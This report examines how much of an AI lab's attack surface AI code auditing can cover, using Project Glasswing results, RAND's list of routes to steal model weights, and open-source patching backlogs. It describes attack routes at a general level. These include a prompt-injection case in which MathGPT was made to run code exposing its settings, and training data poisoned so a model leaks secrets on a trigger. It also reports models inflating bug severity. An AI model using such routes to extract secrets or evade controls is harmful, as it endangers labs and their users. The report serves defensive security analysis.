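# Parts of an AI lab's attack surface that AI code auditing cannot reach

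## What AI code auditing does and what it needs in order to work

A frontier developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A thief would most want the files that hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. A thief might also want the training methods (the code, data recipes and experimental results that show how to build the next model) or users' conversations and documents. Credentials (passwords, access keys and the tokens that programs use to log in to one another) are worth stealing mainly because they give access to everything else.

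An AI lab's attack surface is every point where an outsider or insider could gain unauthorized access to its systems. It includes the public website, employees' laptops, the cloud accounts that store the model weights, the low-level software inside network switches, and the help desk that resets passwords. Much of it is software the lab did not write, including dependencies, which the lab's own software needs in order to run. Dependencies often have dependencies of their own. Some points on the attack surface are open because a programmer made a mistake. A zero-day is a mistake that attackers use before a fix exists.

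In AI code auditing, an AI model reads source code, looks for security flaws caused by programmers' mistakes, confirms them and proposes fixes. AI labs now audit their own products this way, and the results are good enough to make it worth asking how much of the attack surface the method covers.

### From a codebase to a deployed fix

AI code auditing works better with a harness than with a single coding assistant pointed at a repository (a project's store of code) and asked for vulnerabilities. A harness is ordinary software that cuts the job into small pieces, gives each piece to a separate agent (a running copy of the model with tools) and collects the results. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried using a single assistant and was disappointed. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one such session on a hundred-thousand-line repository usefully covers perhaps a tenth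 of a percent of the surface before the model's working memory fills up.

An AI code audit starts by mapping the codebase. At Cloudflare, an agent reads the repository from the top down, assigns subsystems to subagents, and produces a document describing how the program builds, where outside input enters, and where trusted code meets untrusted code. Google Cloud's harness, Mantis, summarizes files, then directories, then the whole repository. Betz and Shah (2026) report in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that this method cuts the amount of text the models must process by more than 85%.

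Each scanning agent then gets one class of attack and one place to look for it. Cloudflare typically runs about fifty agents at once. One might check a single function for command injection, where the program runs an attacker's input as a command. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, assigns each job a target file. In the core of its prompt, Mozilla essentially tells the model that the file contains a bug and asks for the bug and a test that triggers it, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

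A prompt like that assumes there is a bug, and models tend to report one whether or not it exists. According to Betz and Shah, fewer than 7% of the flaws that naive scanning reports are real. The harness therefore requires the agent to demonstrate each suspected flaw by writing code that should trigger it and running that code in an isolated environment. If nothing breaks, the agent revises its guess and tries again. At Cloudflare, a separate agent, which cannot report findings of its own, then tries to refute the claim. Further agents merge duplicates and, for a flaw in a shared library, work out whether outside input can reach it through the programs that use the library. Attackers cannot exploit a bug they cannot reach, and Cloudflare considers this tracing the most important stage.

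Severity is harder to judge. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. It relies on telltale memory errors rather than building a working attack. One such flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser confines each site's code to a restricted process and an attacker must combine several flaws to escape it. The models also tend to overrate severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a check, mostly by outside security firms, of 1,752 open-source findings that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as deserving the rating, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

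What counts as a "real" flaw also depends on who is judging. Anthropic (2026), in the glossary to its disclosure dashboard, counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as true positives. Maintainers can be stricter. Those of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

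A confirmed flaw needs a patch, and the same models can draft one. When Cloudflare let a model do so, a few of the patches fixed the original bug but silently broke something else. Regression tests, which check that what worked before still works, are meant to catch this. At Google Cloud, an evaluation agent recompiles the program and runs the tests, and only patches that pass go to a human reviewer.

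Deployment means getting the corrected version onto every machine that runs the old one. Some security teams now aim to do this within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare objects that if regression testing takes a day, a two-hour target means skipping it. The company would rather build systems where a single flaw gives an attacker little and a fix can go everywhere at the same time.

### Results on code that the owner controls

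The largest body of evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any general release. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft among the participants. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, with most partners finding hundreds each. This total comes from the company that makes the model, and it counts vulnerabilities found, not those fixed. Outsiders could not check it at the time because the industry's convention is to keep a new flaw private for up to 90 days while the software's owner works on a patch.

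Cloudflare's share was 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. These figures also come from Anthropic's update, which says Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own post mentions more than fifty repositories but gives no total number of bugs.

Mozilla's case is much better documented, because Mozilla shipped the fixes and published a sample of the bug reports behind them. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview identified 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, of which 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the published bugs had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20, even though people and automated testing tools had been attacking Firefox throughout. The work also took over 100 people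 contributing code, and Mozilla says it still has bugs to work through.

In the logs of Mozilla's harness, agents repeatedly tried to escape the browser's restricted process with a trick that human researchers had used in earlier years. The attempts failed, and the audit found nothing there, because Mozilla had since changed the design to rule out that whole family of attacks.

Other owners are fixing at a similar pace. Microsoft shipped nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026 and more than 5,100 over the year to that point, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). It credits AI tools for the increase. Ownership seems to matter a good deal. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, while volunteer maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws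 that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code.

### What the labs report about their own code

All three big labs say they audit themselves this way, but none gives many totals. OpenAI built an agent called Aardvark, since renamed Codex Security. *Introducing Aardvark* describes it as running continuously across OpenAI's internal codebases and checking each new change against a model of what the project has to protect. It identified 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories, but these were already known or had been planted, so the test cannot show how many unknown vulnerabilities the agent misses.

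OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* gives two examples of vulnerabilities found in internal use. One was a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on their behalf, potentially to internal systems. The other was a critical authentication flaw across tenants, the isolated accounts of separate customers. OpenAI's security team patched these and many other issues within hours, which shows AI code auditing at its best.

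Anthropic's *Claude Code Security* calls Claude "extremely effective" at securing the company's systems but doesn't elaborate. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, gives more detail. Claude now writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and several review agents, each with a narrow focus, examine every proposed change. The share of changes that draw a substantive comment has risen from 16% to 54%. People still approve every change in the most sensitive codebases, and elsewhere they check a sample of the automated approvals.

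Clinton reports that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. He does not separate security incidents from outages, so the figure does not measure how many break-ins the reviews would prevent. It does suggest that a good reviewer misses many problems even in code that the lab owns outright.

Google scans the widest range of material. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) describes scanning the company's own software, open-source code, vendor-managed applications and firmware with several models, because different models suit different classes of flaw. A clean result therefore depends partly on which model did the scanning. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model Google tuned for security work, found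 55 confirmed issues in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, 10 of which two other capable models had missed.

### Three conditions

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla concludes from its own experience that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." This is at least plausible for a browser, because Mozilla has all of Firefox's code, the flaws in question are errors in that code, and Mozilla can fix them and send the fixes to users. A lab's attack surface is much more varied. Code auditing closes a route into the lab only if the lab can read the code, the flaw is in the code, and the lab can fix it and deploy the fix. An invented case for each condition shows how it can fail by itself.

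- **The lab can read the code.** A lab buys network switches whose maker supplies the internal software only as an encrypted file. The login routine contains an error that a scanning agent would spot in minutes, but the lab has no source code to give it.
- **The flaw lies in the code.** An engineer shares a storage folder of model weights with a colleague and picks "anyone in the company" from the menu, where "this person" was the right choice. The storage software does exactly what its programmers intended. An audit of every line would come back clean, and four thousand people could copy the weights.
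- **The lab can fix it and deploy the fix.** An agent finds a serious flaw in an open-source image library. The lab corrects the copy in its own service that afternoon. The same library also sits inside a video-conferencing appliance that only the vendor can update, and the vendor's next release is six weeks away.

Partial cases are common. A lab can read an open-source dependency as easily as its own code. If the official fix is slow to arrive, the lab can keep a privately patched copy, but it must then maintain that copy.

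### Other security uses of the same model

The conditions apply to reading source code, which is only one use of a capable model in security work. Clinton treats the other uses separately from code review. Anthropic is setting up continuous AI-driven attacks on its staging environment, a test copy of the live service, to catch flaws that arise where two services make wrong assumptions about each other. For example, one service might skip an identity check because its programmers believed the other had already done it. Each program can look fine when read separately, and the flaw shows up when somebody attacks the two together. Betz and Shah write that Google Cloud also has agents that inspect live settings, comparing its production systems with its security rules.

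A model can also find programming errors without source code. A compiled program consists of machine instructions, usually without the names and comments that help a reader, so analysing it takes more effort. Google scans compiled programs and firmware, although it tests both last, and it requires suppliers to formally validate their own testing and repairs. Encryption would also hinder this kind of analysis on the switch software in the invented case, but plenty of closed software is compiled but not encrypted.

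AI can also help stop attacks that a code audit would miss because they involve no faulty program. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer. An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to push the transfer through.

A model can therefore often examine parts of a lab that it cannot audit by reading source code. Each of the other methods needs something different, such as a running system that the lab has permission to attack, a compiled file that it can take apart, or records of what people and programs did. Whichever method finds a flaw, someone still has to repair it. A lab that finds a flaw by taking apart a vendor's firmware has to wait for the vendor's update, though it can isolate or unplug the device in the meantime.

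## How many known attack routes depend on flaws in code

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, contains one of the most detailed public lists of ways to steal an AI model. It describes 38 attack vectors (distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights) and estimates which attackers could use each one. Checking the list against the three conditions gives a rough idea of how far code auditing can reach. By the count below, 14 of the 38 vectors depend on a flaw in code, and only four of those 14 are likely to involve code the lab wrote itself.

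### Five tiers of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into tiers by operational capacity, which combines the people, time and money behind a single operation. Attackers in each tier can do everything that attackers in lower tiers can.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
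| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Insiders are in the same tier as criminal syndicates, despite having far less money and expertise, because they already have access and defending against them costs about as much.

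A parallel scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the defences. A lab at SL3 can probably stop attackers at OC3, and the other levels match up in the same way, though RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Each level has a list of concrete measures. For example, SL1 includes multifactor authentication and reasonably prompt software updates, and SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and tight limits on who can access the weights.

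RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed an attack vector if there was evidence of real attackers using it, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several testified to secret cases. The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each tier, from 1 to 5. RAND showed them tentative scores, invited objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

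Each score is the estimated chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary security. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. A frontier developer should be harder to attack than the average company, but it will also face many more attempts. The experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about states and about physical, supply chain and human routes, so the estimates are least reliable for many of the routes that have least to do with code.

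### Sorting the nine categories

RAND groups the vectors by how the attacker gets in. For code auditing, it matters more whether the attack needs faulty code and, if so, who wrote that code and who can read it. The sorting below is this report's own, based on the description of each vector and most of the examples given for it. Others could reasonably place several vectors differently.

**Running unauthorized code** means making a computer execute the attacker's commands. All four of its vectors exploit software flaws: flaws with a patch the victim has not installed, known flaws without a complete patch, individual zero-days, and bulk access to zero-days. Only individual zero-days are likely to be in the lab's own code. The known flaws are mostly in other people's software, and an attacker with a large stock of zero-days can pick one in a phone or router that the lab cannot inspect.

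**Compromising existing credentials** covers attackers tricking people into revealing passwords, guessing passwords, finding exposed ones, and using access they already have to collect more. Exposed credentials often appear in source code, so that vector counts as a flaw in the lab's own code, but the other three don't require faulty software.

**Undermining the access control system** means attacking the machinery that checks identities and permissions. Attacks in this category vary the most in whether they depend on flaws in code. An attacker might exploit a coding error, a weak encryption scheme or a deliberately planted backdoor. They might also steal a secret that the whole system relies on, such as the private key of a certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites), and that theft can happen entirely outside the lab.

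**Bypassing the primary security system** requires no programming mistake. An attacker can use a wrong setting, a forgotten copy of the weights or a neglected access route, such as an old login method that skips multifactor authentication.

**AI-specific attacks** include exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, planting malicious components in it, and writing prompts that make a model run harmful code. The remaining two, model extraction and model distillation, use the same interface as customers, with the service working as designed. The attacker sends many queries and either works out some of the weights from the answers or trains an imitation model on them.

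**Nontrivial access to data or networks** covers getting into computers with no network connection, eavesdropping, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from leaks such as sound, power use or radio emissions. **Unauthorized physical access** ranges from walking into a server room to a military takeover. Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms is the only one of these ten vectors that clearly depends on faulty code, and the software in those devices is usually closed-source.

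In **supply chain attacks**, an AI auditor can read third-party code in the lab's codebase, but not the code in most of the services and equipment the lab buys. A vendor with access to the lab's data is a risk even if its software has no flaws, because a thief can steal the vendor's password. **Human intelligence** has five vectors, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and none of them depends on a flaw in code.

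| Where the flaw lies | Number of vectors | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own code | 4 | Individual zero-days; exposed credentials; coding errors in access control; prompt-triggered code execution |
| Outside code that the lab can read but cannot fix at the source | 7 | Flaws with an uninstalled patch; flaws without a full patch; weak encryption or authentication schemes; intentional backdoors; flaws in machine-learning software; malicious machine-learning components; third-party code in the codebase |
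| Code that the lab cannot read | 3 | Zero-days in bulk; electronic locks, cameras and alarms; services and equipment |
| No code flaw needed | 24 | Social engineering; password guessing; expanding existing access; stolen protocol secrets; all three ways of bypassing security; model extraction; model distillation; all three kinds of nontrivial access; the six other physical routes; vendors with access; all five human routes |
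| **Total** | **38** | |

### Close calls

Four is a generous count of the vectors that depend on flaws in the lab's own code. Most of the zero-days that RAND cites were in products such as iPhones, and labs buy much of their access control from other companies. The count includes zero-days and access control because attackers can also look for mistakes in software that the lab wrote, where auditing works best.

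It is less clear whether exposed credentials count as a flaw in code. Four of RAND's six examples involve keys or passwords in code repositories, software packages or phone apps, and an agent reading the source would find them. Deleting a key from the code isn't enough, though, because anyone who has already copied it can keep using it until the lab cancels it. The other two examples are a misconfigured server and the habit of writing passwords on sticky notes.

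Prompt-triggered code execution depends only partly on flaws in code. The application MathGPT, for example, used the language model GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python programs, which it then ran. An attacker used prompts to make MathGPT run code that gave access to its private settings. An auditor could point out that the application runs whatever code the model writes, but attackers could still manipulate the model.

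Encryption can be weak even when the programmer has implemented a published scheme perfectly, because the scheme itself can be flawed. A code audit can flag a method that experts already know to be broken, such as the hash function MD5, but replacing it is hard if other organizations' systems still depend on it. Malicious components aren't coding mistakes either, since the code does what its author wanted, but someone who reads it before installation might notice the malicious behavior.

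A flaw with an available patch needs no auditing. Someone has already found it, and the lab only has to install the update.

Some of the 24 routes that need no code flaw can still use one. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET of 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach disconnected computers. Almost half ran automatically, through a software flaw, when someone plugged the device in. The rest worked without this automatic execution. Expanding existing access, neglected login methods and vendors with access might also involve code flaws. Moving all four routes into the code groups would leave 20 of the 38 outside them, still more than half.

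### Why the count is not a measure of risk

Each vector counts once, however likely it is, so a military takeover counts as much as phishing. The totals also depend on how finely RAND divided attacks into vectors. Physical access has seven vectors, while a single vector covers all third-party code, which is often most of the code an organization has.

Real attacks also combine vectors. The thieves who broke into the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a patch more than two years earlier. The thieves used the flaw to install a program that recorded keystrokes, then used the employee's captured password to reach sensitive company material. The table lists expanding access with a stolen password as needing no code flaw, but these thieves got the password through one, and a software update would have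 blocked this route.

RAND warns that more investment against unauthorized code does not make up for gaps in physical security or in defences against human intelligence. A thief needs only one complete path to the weights. Breach records show which paths attackers actually take better than a list of vectors does, but they leave out many highly resourced state attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public.

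### What criminals can do and what takes a state

Many of the 24 routes without a code flaw are cheap enough for attackers other than states to use. RAND reports that criminals could pay $400 a month to rent a phishing service that can defeat multifactor authentication. Guessing passwords costs at most a few dollars per attack. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs $180, and the attacker can leave it in an office for someone to plug in.

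Criminals without state backing can also carry out physical attacks. Thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In Chicago, robbers incapacitated a guard and took servers from a data facility that others had already broken into three times in two years. A foreign agency that wants to hide its involvement can hire local criminals for such attacks.

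According to RAND, eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND says only a few states can break widely used encryption schemes. Stealing a secret that undermines a whole protocol probably takes a very well-resourced attacker. Opening up security hardware with acid, lasers or extreme cold probably does too, and few organizations have reason to develop that skill. States and exceptionally large criminal organizations could seize a building by military force.

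Attacks on code also vary with the attacker's tier. Ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise probe for known flaws. Zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each when RAND was writing, so a syndicate with a million dollars could afford some. A state may have dozens. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty may have some that work against the defences themselves.

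None of the attack methods that seem to require a state depends on a flaw in the lab's own code, so auditing that code covers a smaller share of what attackers can do as they become more capable. Auditing may also matter more against weaker attackers than it did in 2024. RAND made its estimates before models were finding software flaws by the thousand, and said that feasibility could change substantially. If a small group can now use a model to find its own zero-days, OC2 attackers may be able to carry out attacks that used to require a large budget.

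### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Everything so far concerns model weights, which are huge files that a lab can keep on a limited number of guarded servers. Research secrets are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A new training method might exist in code, in a design document, on a whiteboard and in the memories of thirty people. Code auditing can protect the repository but not the other copies.

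Some of the most valuable ideas are very short. Workshop participants said that a secret as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Side-channel attacks are too slow to steal terabytes of weights, but stealing a few lines of code or the gist of a diagram takes very little bandwidth.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors in the same nine categories, and mark six as new. Four are forms of watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading someone's screen over their shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in an apparently innocent conversation. The fifth is the risk from former employees, and the sixth is training data poisoned to teach a model to copy secrets somewhere less secure when a trigger appears. None of the six requires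 a flaw in ordinary program code. The new list also drops some vectors, such as password guessing and model distillation, and adds others besides these six, such as seduction, so the 44 are not simply the old 38 plus six.

Attackers can steal information just by looking at a screen. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies in eight countries captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts. Nearly half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

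The twenty experts who contributed to the 2026 ratings consistently put human intelligence at the top of their concerns. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigurations, former employees, social engineering and weaknesses in the software supply chain. These routes work mainly because people and procedures fail, so the attacker doesn't need much skill. Of these, reading code helps most with the supply chain.

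A coding assistant with access to a lab's entire codebase creates another route, because it might suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it. An auditing agent that can read everything poses a similar problem if its reports reach people without the same access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five attacker tiers. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or works on protected insights from home. The experts mostly accepted that the higher levels would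 seriously disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the disruption.

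## Flaws in open-source dependencies that the lab cannot fix

A lab can read nearly all the open-source software it runs, and AI code auditing finds many flaws there. But fixing them at the source is up to each project's maintainers, many of whom are unpaid. Seven of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve this problem, which affects every layer of software between the hardware and the model.

No lab publishes a full list of this software, but the usual layers are well known. The bottom layer is an operating system, nearly always Linux. Programs run in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs, and a small tool such as runc starts each container. A cluster scheduler such as Kubernetes, Slurm or Ray assigns jobs across thousands of machines. Researchers write training code on top of a framework such as PyTorch. An inference server such as vLLM then loads the finished weights and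 answers users' requests, so an attacker who takes it over is already on a machine with the weights in memory.

Anthropic's models have found flaws in several of these layers. Anthropic (2026) lists the resulting CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) on a dashboard of its open-source findings. Two of these flaws let an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain higher privileges. A flaw in runc let a container write to files on the machine running it, and one in Firecracker, a tool for running isolated virtual machines, let a virtual machine corrupt memory outside itself. None of the CVE records public by early November 2026 concerns a training framework or an inference server, but most findings are still secret, so this is weak evidence that such software is sound.

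### Where a finding stalls

A finding starts as a candidate, a suspected flaw that a model has reported and nobody has checked. Anthropic had 37,966 of these on 2 November 2026. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had been sent to a maintainer. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says many others are real bugs it hasn't had the capacity to report.

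A further 3,225 findings went to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything, bringing the total to 5,087 reports across 680 projects. In June, Patrick Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace then. The number of unreported candidates has since grown by about half. Attackers would also want to steal a list of tens of thousands of suspected flaws, many of them unfixed.

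Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets the usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw, counted from the day it is reported to the maintainer. It allows 14 more days if a fix is on its way, and the target drops to seven days if attackers are already using a critical flaw. If the maintainer hasn't replied after 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes at the deadline.

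The maintainer's patch first goes into the development version of the project. Users usually get it with the next release, which can be weeks away. In autumn 2026, curl had fixes for 22 vulnerabilities waiting for release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) explains that the project moved the release a few weeks earlier, to 14 October, because one of the vulnerabilities was serious.

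The lab then has to notice the release, test it and install it everywhere. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) summarizes a report by IBM and Red Hat that cites two studies of this last stage. In one, companies took an average of 55 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws in their applications. In the other, fixing half of the flaws in third-party components took 358 days. Neither study is about AI labs, which probably patch faster than most companies.

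Patching quickly matters more than it used to, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

### 629 patches or 217

Anthropic believes that maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has reported, or about 12%. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the count as 97 of 1,596, or 6%. VulnCheck gives a much lower figure of 217, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which has one line per finding.

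| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The ledger and the dashboard agree on almost everything else. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger: 4,866 entries reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, plus the 217 that are. These add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. The dispute is therefore about 412 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched on the dashboard but hasn't marked as fixed in the ledger.

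Timing probably explains much of this. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a patch has landed after the report. The ledger keeps the project's name and the type of bug secret until the disclosure window closes. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, to give users time to install it. A recent patch can therefore appear in the total before outsiders can see which flaw it fixed.

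But the wait can't explain the whole gap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger in early September. Most of the missing entries should have appeared within 45 days, by late October, but the ledger had gained only 15 by 2 November. Anthropic can extend the wait when a patch is hard to deploy, and it updates the ledger in occasional batches. Garrity suspects nobody is reviewing the ledger carefully enough. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article came out.

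VulnCheck's research suggests that 217 fixes is too low a figure. VulnCheck searched CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, and found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. A project can get a CVE number before it ships a fix, so this isn't a count of patches either, but that many CVEs would be surprising if there were only 217 fixes. The figure of 629 comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't yet check all of it.

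VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in ledger entries marked as duplicates, which went from two to 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first, but Anthropic's glossary defines duplicates as two of Anthropic's own findings that turn out to be the same bug. Other people do find some bugs first, though. Garrity found 18 flaws in the September ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

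VulnCheck sells data about which vulnerabilities matter, and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so both have a commercial interest in how the results are read. VulnCheck's key takeaways compare the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen. But even by Anthropic's figures, seven out of eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

Companies do much better at fixing flaws in their own code. Anthropic's commercial customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't publish how many flaws the customers found or how serious they were. Still, a company can assign a paid engineer to a bug the same day, without a private report or a disclosure deadline.

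### The maintainers' side

Until early 2026, maintainers mostly complained that AI-generated reports were worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said this changed suddenly: "Now we have real reports." Stenberg said around the same time that he was spending hours a day on them.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. The service removes the queue at the security firms by having maintainers check the findings themselves. Anthropic recommends it only for teams that already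 keep up with their serious reports.

curl signed up and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email on 5 November. VulnCheck's count of 19 rejections among 34 reports was an interim one. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdict on all 45:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

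Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but says they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often, though he adds that curl has recently become stricter about what counts as one. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven bugs were still open when he wrote, and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme.

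The developers of the encryption library wolfSSL had a similar experience. They received 74 reports, of which two were false and five were added to the public vulnerability catalogue, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also quotes Stenberg crediting the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years. A project may have to read dozens of reports to find one that serious.

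When maintainers fix a bug they don't consider a vulnerability, they don't normally publish a security advisory. A lab that prioritizes security fixes will therefore be slow to install the update. If the maintainers have misjudged the bug, the lab is exposed until it does.

Some maintainers have taken time off. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026, citing volunteer burnout caused by a surge of AI-generated reports. Its team did not reserve or publish any CVEs during the pause. Ulises Gascón, who took part in the pause, writes in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that the team kept watch for emergencies and none came. The foundation had already published 34 CVEs in September before the break, a record for one month. By late October its total for the year was 146, compared with three in 2025. Gascón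 expects another break around the end of the year.

Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects (TNW, August 2026). Credits pay for a model's work, but much of the missing work is human review. Node.js, the most important OpenJS project, has stopped paying people who report vulnerabilities because it has no dedicated funding for those payments. In a 2024 survey of maintainers that Kumari cites, 60% had quit or considered quitting. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices, although the survey can't show that the pay was the cause.

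Projects are also simplifying their procedures. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) reports that Node.js has cut its security release process from 36 steps to seven and no longer requires secrecy until the release is out. Working in the open makes it easier for others to help, but it also lets attackers watch. Researchers are now using Node.js to test which flaws are minor enough to fix in the open.

### Flaws that may never get an official fix

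More time and money would help with a backlog, but they would help less with flaws that no one is in a position to fix or that the maintainers don't want to change.

**No active maintainer.** Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports by November. Some of the other 1,452 reports were probably recent, and some projects patch without replying, but others may have nobody left to answer. In that case, the flaw eventually becomes public unfixed when Anthropic's deadline passes. Labs can buy some protection from companies such as TuxCare and NodeSource, which offer security support for old JavaScript software that its developers have stopped updating.

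The fix for a flaw may exist only in a new version of the dependency that isn't compatible with the lab's code. IBM and Red Hat give the example of Spring Framework, a toolkit for Java programs. Owners of older applications that use it may have to check that everything still works before they upgrade. Labs may also hesitate to upgrade during a large training run, which can last for months, because changing its framework partway through could alter the results or crash the run.

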